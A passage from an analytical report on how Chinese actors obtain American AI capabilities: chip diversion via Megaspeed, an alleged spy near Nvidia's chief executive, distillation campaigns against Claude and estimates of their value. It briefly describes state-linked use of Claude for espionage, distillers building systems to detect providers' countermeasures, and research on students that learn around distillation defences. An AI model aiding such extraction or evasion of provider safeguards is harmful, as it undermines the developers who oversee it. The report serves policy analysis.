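The rule will make cases from before and after November 2026 hard to compare. A rental that was lawful in October may be a violation by spring, so recorded Chinese violations could rise even if Chinese companies do nothing new. An increase for that reason would not show whether Beijing was involved.

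### Has Beijing helped or hindered the chip trade?

There is more evidence of Beijing controlling lawful chip purchases than of Beijing helping smugglers. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, not to buy the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Liberal.gr's *Χουάνγκ (CEO Nvidia) για την απαγόρευση από την Κίνα* covers the report and the disappointed response of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Beijing later reportedly approved orders for the more powerful H200. Rejecting a weaker chip while accepting a stronger one makes sense for a government that wants customers for its own chipmakers but still needs computing power they cannot yet supply.

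These decisions suggest that Chinese officials watch the AI chip trade closely. If billions of dollars' worth of forbidden servers did enter the country, some of those officials probably noticed, since the goods had to cross a border that Chinese customs controls. They would have had little reason to interfere, because China isn't responsible for enforcing American export law. The most plausible level of state support is therefore tolerance, though this is an inference from how tightly China controls the border and how much the chips matter, and no published document confirms it. Evidence that a state fund knowingly paid for diverted chips, or that customs officers were ordered to let them through, would raise the assessment to material support, while evidence that Chinese customs had seized smuggled Nvidia servers would lower it.

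Washington may soon judge other governments by a similar standard. In the November rule, the Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions. The United States could impose these as a matter of policy, without accepting that such tolerance breaks international law.

### The alleged spy close to Nvidia's chief executive

The Megaspeed case also became a spying case at the end of October 2026, when the New York Times reported that a memo among senior American officials cited intelligence that Alice Huang worked for the Ministry of State Security. *China's top spy agency recruited woman who targeted Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (Barnes, Mickle and colleagues) reports that the ministry recruited her to collect information on Jensen Huang, with whom she had a close relationship. The two are not related. People briefed on the intelligence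 said the ministry wanted to learn about American AI chips and perhaps to influence Nvidia to push for the sale of its best ones to China.

The memo's existence is well reported, but the reporting does not establish that Alice Huang was a spy. The Washington Post also described the memo, which Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, oversaw in March. It drew on a CIA report, and a person familiar with the matter told the Post that Rubio had stated the agency's findings more assertively than the agency had. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said on 12 November that the Justice Department had not determined whether Huang was a spy and that the FBI was investigating. Reuters could not verify the allegation, which China's foreign ministry called "groundless" and a "smear".

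Some of the people involved also had other goals. A former official who worked on chip policy told the Post that members of Trump's national security team "wanted to destroy the influence Jensen had over the president", because Jensen Huang had argued for selling more chips to China. Such motives are a reason to be careful with a version of the intelligence that someone had already made more pointed, though they do not make the intelligence itself wrong.

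Singapore's findings are of little help in judging the Chinese state's part. *How Jensen Huang fell* (2026) reports that the authorities there were investigating commercial offences, not espionage. They found too little evidence to connect Alice Huang with suspected false declarations about servers, but concluded that she had knowingly misstated her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning. Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised company secrets, but it said so on the day it announced an investigation, before investigators could have found much.

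Jensen Huang's resignation on 12 November is poor evidence about Chinese intelligence. Nvidia gave no reason for it, but it came four days after he admitted an affair and one day after the New York Times reported another relationship, with an executive who worked under him.

If the intelligence is accurate, this would be the closest AI parallel to the case of Yanjun Xu, the Chinese officer who recruited insiders at aviation companies, because a state agency would have directed someone to collect information from Nvidia, the most important company in the AI supply chain. That would not show that the ministry ran Megaspeed's chip business. Alice Huang became a controlling shareholder in 2023, and the ministry might have approached her afterwards because she already had such good access to Nvidia. If it recruited her before she bought her stake, or paid for the stake, the chip trade itself would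 look more like a state operation. An indictment that included messages from her handlers would settle much of this. If the FBI dropped the case, that would weaken the allegation but not disprove it.

### Which cases the public gets to see

The known cases are a poor sample of what has happened. American prosecutors can usually try only people they can arrest, so their cases over-represent insiders who live in the United States. They may indict a hacker who stays in Chengdu, but he will not stand trial. They could try Xu only because he travelled to Belgium in 2018 to meet a source and the Belgian police arrested him.

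Careless thieves are also easier to catch. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who follows Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Ding had gone "on a marketing spree" with the technology he was accused of stealing. A trained officer would not advertise what he had taken, so the methods of thieves like Ding are little guide to what a state operation would look like.

Suppose ten insiders steal secrets for their own profit and state hackers carry out another ten thefts. Companies catch five of the insiders, and the police arrest them. Intelligence agencies detect two of the state operations but keep quiet to protect their sources. The public record will show five thefts for private profit and none by the state, although the state was responsible for half of the thefts.

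Prosecutors' priorities can distort the record in the other direction. If prosecutors look harder for Chinese suspects, they will find more of them, whatever share of thefts is actually linked to China. Under the China Initiative, which the first Trump administration started and the Biden administration ended in 2022, the Justice Department brought a series of mostly failed cases against academics of Chinese origin. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, Chhabria said in the Ding case that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country.

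Political choices matter as well. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has said that several agencies wanted to put Megaspeed on a list of companies suspected of smuggling, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports*. Yet the Commerce Department reportedly halted its inquiry and the Justice Department took over the case, according to The News International's *How one executive's alleged exposure to foreign intelligence tests America's AI chip*. Victims also keep quiet. OpenAI told its staff about an intrusion more than a year before it became news.

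Even a case against a state-owned company can end without a conviction. The Justice Department accused companies in the Pangang Group of scheming to steal DuPont's process for making a white pigment, in the first prosecution of a Chinese state-owned enterprise under the Economic Espionage Act. It dropped the charges mid-trial and cannot bring them again, as Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* explains. A lack of convictions for state-backed theft is therefore only modest evidence that such theft is rare.

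No Chinese state body is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model. This is slight evidence that such theft is not routine, because repeated thefts would give investigators, defectors and journalists more chances to expose one. It is very weak evidence that no theft has ever happened, because a state that copied one model, ran it on its own computers and published nothing might leave no sign that outsiders could recognise.

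The table gives the level of state involvement that the public evidence supports in each case.

| Case | Chinese state's level | What would raise it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's theft from Google, 2022–23 | General encouragement of his business; no sign that officials knew of the theft | A request from an official during the copying; a grant from a body that knew the source | Proof that Shanghai and the two state entities turned him down |
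| OpenAI intrusion, 2023 | No Chinese link known | Technical traces of a known Chinese group; the stolen details at a Chinese developer | Identification of a private hacker |
| Mercor breach, 2026 | No Chinese link known | A state agency that paid for the break-in or the data | Proof that the hackers acted only for profit |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Direction, or state agencies themselves, for spying with Claude; no known theft of AI | An AI laboratory among the victims, with research or weights taken | Technical evidence against Anthropic's attribution |
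| Megaspeed's suspected diversion | Tolerance, by inference | State money for diverted chips; orders to customs to let them in | Seizures by Chinese customs; proof that the chips stayed abroad |
| Moonshot's alleged use of restricted chips | No state role shown | A ministry or local government that paid for the servers | Proof that Moonshot lawfully rented them |
| Alleged spying on Nvidia | Direction, if the disputed intelligence is right | An indictment with messages from handlers | An FBI finding that Alice Huang had no tie to the ministry |

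## How much Chinese developers gain from distillation

Who was behind a campaign is a separate question from how much the taken material was worth. For distillation, the ideal way to measure that worth would be an experiment on two identical copies of a partly trained Chinese model. One copy would finish its training with the answers collected from American models, and the other without them. Both would use the same methods and computing power. The difference between their scores would be the gain from distillation.

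That difference depends on what the second copy gets in place of the missing answers. A developer that lost access to Claude could pay experts to write examples, generate them with its own model, or collect them from another company's open model. The fair comparison is with whatever it would really have used, and these substitutes have improved. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who has written more about this question than almost anyone, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best open-weight models are now so strong that developers no longer need Claude or GPT as a teacher.

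According to CNAS, outsiders cannot run the experiment because they would need the developer's unfinished model, its private training data, and the distilled answers, which are scattered across the American companies that supplied them. A full training run also costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, projects that the cost will pass $1 billion by 2027.

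The first of these obstacles is smaller than CNAS suggests, because DeepSeek and Moonshot have published some of their base models, the versions that exist before the later stages of training. But these base models may already have been trained on the outputs of American models, which would mean they aren't a clean starting point.

Comparing finished models doesn't show how much Chinese developers gain from distillation. According to CNAS, Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software faults, than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Distillation could produce this pattern, because worked answers to coding and mathematics problems are probably easier to collect. But so could a decision to use scarce computing power on the skills that customers pay for. Both explanations predict the same scores, so the scores can't distinguish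 between them. If a Chinese model shared an odd mistake with one American model and no others, that would be better evidence that its developer had used the American model's outputs, but it wouldn't show how much they had helped.

### Counting the tokens

Without the experiment, people often argue from the amount of data. CNAS cites Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. It compares this with Epoch AI's estimate that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for the supervised fine-tuning of its R1 model, a stage of training in which a model learns to imitate good answers. CNAS writes that even when the total is divided among the three companies, it exceeds R1's dataset "by orders of magnitude".

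An even split would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times R1's dataset, or about one order of magnitude more. The actual split was far from even, so the table applies Lambert's range to Anthropic's count for each company.

| Company | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Multiple of R1's 6.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 32–85 billion | 5–13 |
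| MiniMax | 13 million | 122–325 billion | 19–51 |

On these figures, DeepSeek took less from Claude than it used in that one stage of training R1. Its exchanges would have had to average about 43,000 tokens each to match the 6.4 billion tokens used in that stage, which is possible if the prompts produced very long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek may also have collected far more from OpenAI or Google. But the comparison with R1 works well only for MiniMax and Moonshot, and neither company made R1.

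The choice of comparison matters even more than the split. DeepSeek has reported that V3, the model on which it built R1, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Everything the three companies took from Claude comes to between 1 and 3 per cent of that total. The campaigns look enormous when compared with R1's fine-tuning data and trivial when compared with V3's full training data, but neither comparison measures the gain. R1's 6.4 billion tokens of fine-tuning data were less than 0.05 per cent of V3's training text, yet that stage did a good deal to turn a general model into one that reasons well and writes readable answers.

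The official figures are too vague to improve on this. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote in their September advisory that six Chinese companies took "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges". Read literally, this implies roughly a thousand tokens per exchange, a tenth of Lambert's lowest figure, but the agencies probably did not intend their figures to be used to calculate an average. They add that by the middle of 2026 Z.AI alone had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop step-by-step reasoning, as Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports.

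Distillation costs Chinese developers too little for their spending to show that they gain much from it. Anthropic has for several generations charged $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet, its mid-priced model. At that rate even 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million, and grey-market resellers charge much less. CNAS argues that distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" for firms in such a cutthroat market if it did not benefit them. This is a good reason to think that the firms expect some benefit, but a company that raises hundreds of millions of dollars can sensibly spend a few million on a modest improvement. The risk of American sanctions suggests that they expect a somewhat larger gain, although they had little reason to fear sanctions when the campaigns began.

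Extra tokens also become less useful as a developer collects more of them. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, put this into a simple formula for the quality of a model that trains on *n* tokens:

quality = *Q* − *k* / *n*^*t*

*Q* is the best quality the developer could reach with unlimited tokens. *k* is larger when the tokens are less informative, and *t*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly extra tokens improve quality. In this model, a company that does not distil can reach the same *Q* as one that does, but it pays more for its tokens or gets worse ones.

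If *k* is twice as large for the company that does not distil, that company needs four times as many tokens to match the distiller's quality when *t* is one half, and sixteen times as many when *t* is one quarter. On these assumptions, distillation makes progress cheaper and faster but does not raise the limit of what a developer can achieve, so its value is better measured by the time and money it saves than by test scores. However, Sen and colleagues assume this formula and do not measure *k* or *t* for any real developer.

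### What small experiments have found

Researchers can approximate the ideal experiment on small models. DeepSeek itself published one of the most useful comparisons in its first paper on R1, in January 2025. Its researchers started with a model from Alibaba's Qwen family that has 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. They trained one version on about 800,000 examples, most of which came from their much larger models, and another by reinforcement learning alone, in which the model attempts problems and learns from whether its answers are correct.

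The distilled version averaged 71.55 per cent over four tests of mathematics, science and coding, against 58.45 for the other. The gap was widest on an advanced school mathematics competition, where the scores were 72.6 and 47.0, and only about three points on an easier set of mathematics problems. This is strong evidence that distillation can help a smaller model a great deal. But DeepSeek was distilling its own model and could see all of its reasoning, whereas American providers usually hide their models' reasoning. The comparison also leaves out the cost of developing the teacher model. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that distillation was effective and economical, but that going beyond the frontier might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

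How much a model gains from distillation also seems to depend on the difficulty of the task. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a stronger model's worked answers. A student model with 3 billion parameters rose from 3.43 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent on GSM8K, a set of word problems for schoolchildren. On MATH, which draws on harder competition problems, it rose only from 11.25 per cent to between 12 and 16. Some of the GSM8K gain may have come from learning the answer format, since a starting score as low as 3.43 per cent suggests that the student had not yet learned to present its answers as the test required.

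Allouah and colleagues mainly studied whether a provider can protect its model by altering the model's answers. They compared a passive student, which learns equally from every answer, with an adaptive one, which gives more weight to the answers it estimates will most improve its performance on a separate set of problems. Against the best existing defences, the adaptive student's accuracy was roughly 50 per cent higher than the passive student's. They also found that students learned something from the short summaries that commercial models show in place of their full reasoning. A skilled developer can therefore learn more from partly protected answers than a simple experiment suggests.

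Other studies show that distillation can fail altogether. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, noticed that earlier researchers had often compared distilled models only with one another, and not with the same models before distillation. They added that comparison for student models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on five mathematics tests, and in most cases the student got worse. The students' makers had already fine-tuned them, and further training on another model's solutions seems to have damaged their existing skills.

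Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 other reasoning tasks on which the teachers had beaten the students by more than 30 percentage points on average. This time most students improved, and the gains were consistent on 11 of the 15 tasks with one pair of teachers and on 10 with another. The stronger teachers helped mainly because they solved more problems, which gave the students more correct examples, and less because their reasoning was better. A large performance gap between teacher and student therefore seems important for a gain, at least for small models.

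*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) tested whether student models learn more from answers that include reasoning. One large Qwen model answered every prompt twice, once directly and once with its reasoning written out, and the researchers trained students of five sizes on each set of answers. On mathematics problems with open-ended answers, training on the reasoned answers raised the score of the largest student, which had 14 billion parameters, from 53.6 to 74.7 per cent. It raised the score of the smallest, which had 0.5 billion, only from 17.7 to 22.4 per cent, and made that student worse at general multiple-choice questions.

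The reasoning was 5 to 20 times as long as the direct answers, so training on it took much more computing power. When Boizard and colleagues gave both methods the same training budget, a larger student trained on direct answers usually did at least as well as a smaller one trained on reasoning, though the difference shrank as the students grew. A mixture containing a quarter to a half reasoning gave most of the benefit. Both groups of students learned from the same teacher, so the study did not measure what distillation adds over no distillation. But the results are another reason to distrust token counts. A company that collected long chains of reasoning could have ten times as many tokens as one that collected direct answers, yet gain far less than ten times the benefit.

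Epoch AI has come closer to testing models that people use. According to CNAS, it made limited measurements of publicly available distilled models and found that distillation meaningfully improved performance on particular tests. This agrees with DeepSeek's result, but the gains may not carry over to the wide range of work that frontier models do.

### From small students to frontier models

A frontier developer should gain less from distillation than these students did, because its model is much larger than any of them and much closer to its teacher in ability. The Qwen student in DeepSeek's comparison was about a twentieth of the size of its teacher, whereas the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months. If Claude and Kimi can both solve a problem, Kimi may learn little from Claude's solution, and the results of Kajitsuka and colleagues suggest that training on it could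 even do harm. The useful answers would come mostly from tasks on which Claude is still well ahead, such as long programming jobs. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model is consistent with this, because the gap is widest when a new model is released.

Other differences could make the gain larger. In the experiments above, the student models only imitated answers. CNAS describes developers who also use American models to clean their data and to grade their own models' attempts, and these uses may be more valuable. Some grading, such as checking a sum, takes no special ability, but judging whether a model has rewritten a large program in another language without breaking any of its features takes a very capable grader, which a Chinese developer may not have. CNAS adds that the value of such grading probably differs a great deal between problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve and problems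 that take 10 million, which none of the small experiments tests.

The training that follows imitation may matter most. CNAS argues that distilled examples start a cycle. A model that has imitated good answers can solve more problems in reinforcement learning, so it learns better strategies, and developers can then train the next model on its improved answers.

A model that makes 64 attempts at a hard problem, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, has only a 6 per cent chance of producing even one correct answer to learn from. If a few distilled examples raise its success rate to 1 in 10, it is almost certain to produce at least one. It then makes rapid progress, where otherwise most of its training on that problem would have been wasted. For a company short of computing power, this faster learning could be worth far more than the distilled answers.

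But the same example can be used to argue that the advantage is temporary, because the first model's developer could train it on easier problems until its success rate rose, or use examples from an open model. Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, makes a similar argument in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). He accepts that outputs from frontier models are a very efficient way to start off a model's reasoning, especially early in training, but thinks distillation is "far from being the primary driver of progress" for Chinese developers and that losing it would not greatly hamper them.

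CNAS and Millidge agree that distillation gives a model a better start but disagree about whether the advantage grows or fades as training continues. The answer could differ by company. A developer with strong reinforcement learning of its own, such as DeepSeek, could probably replace the distilled examples fairly quickly, while a weaker developer might stay dependent on them.

### Is distillation the "critical core"?

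The three American agencies have made the boldest public claim about how much Chinese developers gain. They write that distillation is "not a supplement" to the six companies' development of AI but "the critical core of it", and that it significantly shortens development and lowers costs. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports this as a finding that distillation has enabled Chinese models to narrow the performance gap.

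The agencies say that the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns indicate how central distillation is. That much effort suggests that distillation matters to the companies. The agencies report, for example, that the companies built systems to judge the quality of the answers they received and to detect providers' countermeasures, which they probably would not have done if they made no use of the answers. But companies also spend heavily on things that are not central to their business, as when an airline hides its route plans from competitors, so the effort does not show that distillation is central. The agencies do not report how any model performed with and without the distilled data, or how much time or money a company saved.

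They may have unpublished evidence of this kind, such as a developer's internal tests. Their lists of what each company wanted from each American model are detailed enough to suggest sources beyond the providers' records.

The agencies have a better case when they call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading. They object that it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek says in its technical report that the figure covers only V3's final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments, so it is not the full cost of making the model. But the distilled data probably adds little to that cost. At Claude Sonnet's price, even R1's 6.4 billion tokens of fine-tuning data would have cost less than $100,000. The agencies may instead mean what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data itself. That amount is the right measure of the gain and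 could be far higher, but the agencies do not estimate it.

They also count some benefits that do not come from distillation. The advisory says that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write, analyse and improve software for internal use. This probably helped MiniMax's engineers work faster, as it does engineers at many other companies. That benefit comes from access to Claude, and MiniMax would still have it if it never trained a model on Claude's answers.

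If "critical core" means that several of these companies now rely on distillation to improve skills such as coding, the claim is quite plausible. MiniMax took enough output from Claude for it to be a main ingredient of its fine-tuning, though the case that DeepSeek relies on Claude in this way is much weaker. The public evidence does not support the stronger reading, that the companies would stop making competitive models if they lost access to American ones, because distillation mostly improves models that are already capable. Toner and Millidge both doubt that distillation is the main source of Chinese progress, and Wildeford and Bearman, who want sanctions on the distillers, call the size of the transfer "unclear and disputed".

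CNAS offers two more arguments that Chinese developers depend on distillation. It cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". The remark is telling because it comes from a Chinese researcher, although people who call for more basic research have reason to exaggerate how little of it there is. CNAS also notes that China has fewer companies that sell expert-written data and practice environments for training models, and suggests that distillation fills the gap.

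Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* responds to the second argument. It describes the data industry as easy to enter and predicts that Chinese suppliers will meet any demand. If it is right, developers may distil because the answers are cheap, and China's data industry may be small because developers distil instead of buying data. Losing access to those answers would then be what Interconnected calls a "temporary setback", worst for independent developers and milder for large technology companies with plenty of their own data.

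Counting only what each company collected itself may also understate how far the gains spread. As CNAS points out, once one Chinese developer has trained a model on an American model's outputs and published the weights, other developers can distil from that model freely. DeepSeek could therefore benefit from MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude without sending Claude another prompt. Some of the value would be lost at each step, since the second model learns from an imperfect copy, but nobody has measured how much.

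### Other reasons for the narrowing gap

Debates about how much Chinese developers gain from distillation often focus on why their models are so close to American ones. Just Security puts the average lag since 2023 at about seven months. It cites the Brookings Institution's suggestion that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers come so close with far less computing power. But an average cannot show whether the lag shrank after late 2024, when the agencies say the campaigns began. Even if it did, distillation might not be the only cause, because Chinese companies were also hiring, publishing new methods and buying chips.

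A developer can also learn from a leading competitor without using its models' outputs. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI doubts that developers with little computing power discover new methods faster than those with a lot, and considers whether they instead keep up by replicating other people's innovations. OpenAI's release of o1 in 2024 showed competitors that training a model to reason at length was worth the effort. That knowledge would have saved them many failed experiments even if they had never collected an answer from o1. Replication, like distillation, would leave Chinese models some months behind American ones.

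*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. It uses ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The study covers 106 releases by 12 developers in eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. Developers improved most where they had been furthest behind. Each extra 10 points behind the best rival was associated with an extra 4.8 points of improvement.

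Distillation would produce this pattern if developers used it to repair their weak spots. But a gap can be large because the developer is weak or because the rival is strong, so Raman and colleagues separated the two. If developers improved mainly by learning from the best rival's outputs, those with a stronger rival should produce stronger new models. They found no sign of this. When the rival was 10 points stronger, the new model was an estimated 0.8 points weaker, with an uncertainty range from roughly 3 points weaker to 1.5 points stronger.

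This is only weak evidence against the idea that rivals' models drive progress. The 12 developers are not all Chinese, and Raman and colleagues neither test for distillation nor report results for Chinese companies separately. Their method also removes changes that affect all categories and developers alike in a given quarter, so if every developer got better at everything by distilling the latest American models, the estimate would leave out much of that effect. Votes on which answer people prefer may also fail to reflect skill at the long programming tasks for which the distillers seem to want Claude.

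The same ratings show that models across the field have moved closer to the leader. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading model and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53 per cent, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth fell by 66 per cent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader more than doubled. Raman and colleagues say they cannot identify the cause from their data, but they suggest that improvements may become harder to find near the top, which would let others catch up. If so, some of the narrowing between American and Chinese models would have happened without distillation.

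If distillation accounts for much of the narrowing between American and Chinese models, the Chinese models' scores exaggerate what their developers could do alone. Wildeford and Bearman compare the situation to the Cold War "missile gap", when American policymakers wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles. An American who thinks that distillation explains most of China's progress should be less impressed by Chinese developers and expect them to fall back sharply if they lose access to American models.

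### How to measure the gain better

Chinese developers have probably already measured how much distillation helps them. A competent developer tests a new source of data on a small model before using it in an expensive training run, and often compares versions trained with and without it. The results would be better evidence than anything now public, but the companies have no reason to release them if they would confirm the accusations against them. A former employee might describe them. CNAS recommends studying what Chinese developers say to one another, which would be most useful if it revealed such results and not only admissions that distillation is common.

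American providers could run a limited version themselves. Anthropic has records of the prompts it attributes to Moonshot and of Claude's replies. It could download one of Moonshot's published base models, train one copy on those replies and another on similar data from an open model, and compare the two. This would cost far less than the full training run CNAS has in mind. Moonshot trained the base model of Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, while its exchanges with Claude came to at most 85 billion by Lambert's estimate, about 0.5 per cent as many. To test whether the advantage grows or fades with further training, Anthropic would also have to put both copies through the same reinforcement learning, at extra cost.

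The result would still be incomplete, since Anthropic does not have Moonshot's private data or the answers Moonshot collected from other providers. Anthropic is also one of the accusers, so an independent group should choose the tests and publish the scores whatever they are. But even a rough result for a large model would be more useful than another estimate of how many tokens the companies took. CNAS also wants researchers to map the resellers that supply Chinese developers. That would improve estimates of volume and help providers close accounts, but it would reveal little about how much the developers gain from the answers.

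If American providers managed to block most distillation, the results would also help show how much Chinese developers gain from it. If Interconnected is right, the independent developers Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.AI should fall behind Alibaba and ByteDance and then recover. They should stay behind if distillation is the core of their development. But Washington tightened Chinese access to rented chips in November 2026, so if Chinese models slip further behind during 2027, the loss of computing power could explain it just as well as the loss of Claude's answers.

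## How much stolen weights, research secrets and chips would be worth

Distillation is the best-documented way of taking something from American AI developers, but it may not be the most valuable. Distilled data, stolen models, research secrets and chips are hard to compare because they help the developer that obtains them in different ways. A useful common measure is how many months sooner each lets that developer reach a given level of capability.

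### Turning a gain into months

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, so a developer gains as much by halving the computing power it needs for a given result as by doubling its chips. Hernandez and Brown estimated in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that the effective compute behind the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. They attributed a factor of 25 to better methods, which leaves a factor of about 300,000 for computing power.

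Suppose that better methods multiply efficiency by *g* each year, and that a developer's stock of chips stays the same. A secret that multiplies its effective compute by *k* gives it at once what it would otherwise have had after *t* years, where *g*^*t* = *k*. Solving for *t* gives the time saved:

years saved = ln *k* / ln *g*

For example, if efficiency quadruples every year, it doubles every six months, so a stolen secret that doubles efficiency saves six months. The same formula applies to extra chips, because doubling the number of chips also doubles effective compute.

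### How fast do methods improve?

The answer depends heavily on *g*, which nobody knows well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. It estimates how much capability extra computing power adds by comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained by the same methods. It attributes the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods, and concludes that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

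Ho and colleagues' range runs from 1 to 50. Much of that uncertainty comes from which of Meta's models are used, since two generations of its Llama family imply a fall of four- or fivefold a year and the third implies twentyfold. At the bottom of the range, methods are not improving at all, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips would never have caught up with the secret, and the formula breaks down. When Ho and colleagues looked only at the models with the most efficient methods at each date, their central estimate rose to nine.

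The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, used a slightly different measure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It tracked the least computing power with which anyone had yet reached each of a series of scores. Depending on how one averages the results, that amount fell 16-fold or nearly 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. The author expected it to fall about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

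The results for individual scores vary widely, from a twofold fall a year to a fall of about 30,000-fold. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic argued that two wastefully trained models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, largely determined the averages. The author removed them and got averages of 16 and 44, and the critic withdrew that objection. Other objections remain, including that developers probably tune newer models to do well on public tests. But the critic's own forecast implied a fall of about 13-fold over the next year, so both agreed that the older estimate of threefold was too low for developers who are catching up.

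| Yearly growth in efficiency (*g*) | Basis | Months saved by a doubling | Months saved by a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Older estimate, for 2012–2023 | 7.6 | 25 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 4.6 | 15 |
| 9 | Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 3.8 | 13 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 3.0 | 10 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 2.0 | 6.7 |

The same secret could therefore save nearly eight months or only two. Uncertainty about whether a secret multiplies effective compute by 1.5 or by 2 matters less, since a multiplier of 2 saves only 1.7 times as many months as one of 1.5. The table also shows that faster progress makes theft less valuable, because the developer would have reached the same point sooner on its own.

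MIRI's rate is probably more relevant to a Chinese developer that is following American developers, but it already includes the gains developers make by distilling stronger models and copying their methods. Without those gains, the rate would probably be lower, which would make each secret worth more.

The formula also holds only if the developer's stock of chips is not growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing power used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. A developer that matched that growth while its methods improved sixfold would multiply its effective compute by about 25 a year, and a secret that doubled its effective compute would save it only 2.6 months. Export controls may therefore make a stolen secret more valuable to Chinese developers by leaving them fewer other ways to advance.

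### What a research secret adds

Estimating *k* is no easier, partly because the same secret can be worth different amounts to different developers. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, two innovations may account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both bring larger gains to developers with more computing power. A secret that gives an American laboratory a tenfold gain might give a company with far fewer chips only a threefold one. At *g* = 6, the secret would save that company 7 months instead of 15.

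Both of those innovations were also published, so competitors only had to read about them. American developers now publish much less about their methods, and the next advance of that size could well remain secret for a while.

On the other hand, a developer with few chips may be less able to find such advances by itself. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that a University of Chicago team reviewed past innovations, ran some small tests, and found that developers had needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate the largest innovations. A thief who learns the result avoids those experiments. Scarce chips thus reduce what a developer gains from using a secret but increase what it saves by not having to discover it, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

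Even in a well-controlled experiment, *k* depends on the task. Boizard and colleagues compared training on direct answers with training on long reasoning. On general multiple-choice questions, a student model trained on direct answers did about as well as a smaller one trained on reasoning, with a fifth of the training compute. On open-ended mathematics, the saving was only 1.6-fold. If the choice of which answers to use had been a secret, knowing it would have been worth 11 months for the multiple-choice questions and 3 months for the mathematics, at *g* = 6. Both figures are too high for a whole model, since this kind of training is only one stage of making it.

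Stealing secrets can save a developer no more time than the victim's lead in methods, and this limit doesn't require estimates of *g* and *k*. If an American laboratory's methods are six months ahead of a Chinese developer's, stealing all of them saves the developer six months. Nobody outside the companies knows how far ahead American methods are, or whether they are ahead in every respect.

Figures from Epoch AI cast doubt on a large American lead in methods. Its index of general capability gave OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with roughly an eleventh of the estimated training compute. Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative. Moonshot may also have benefited from Claude's answers, and OpenAI's methods had presumably improved by then. Still, a company that can do this may not need American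 secrets, and some of the secrets it might steal would probably duplicate what it already knows.

A secret loses its value once competitors rediscover it, hire someone who knows it, or read about it in a paper. How quickly this happens must vary a great deal, and there is little evidence about the typical case.

Some so-called algorithmic secrets may be good data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that most of the measured gains in efficiency might come from better training data rather than new methods. If so, a stolen collection of expert-written examples or a set of distilled answers could be worth more than a stolen training recipe. The evidence is recent, and the article says that changing a few assumptions could alter some estimates of *g* by almost a factor of ten.

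### Chips, and the designs for them

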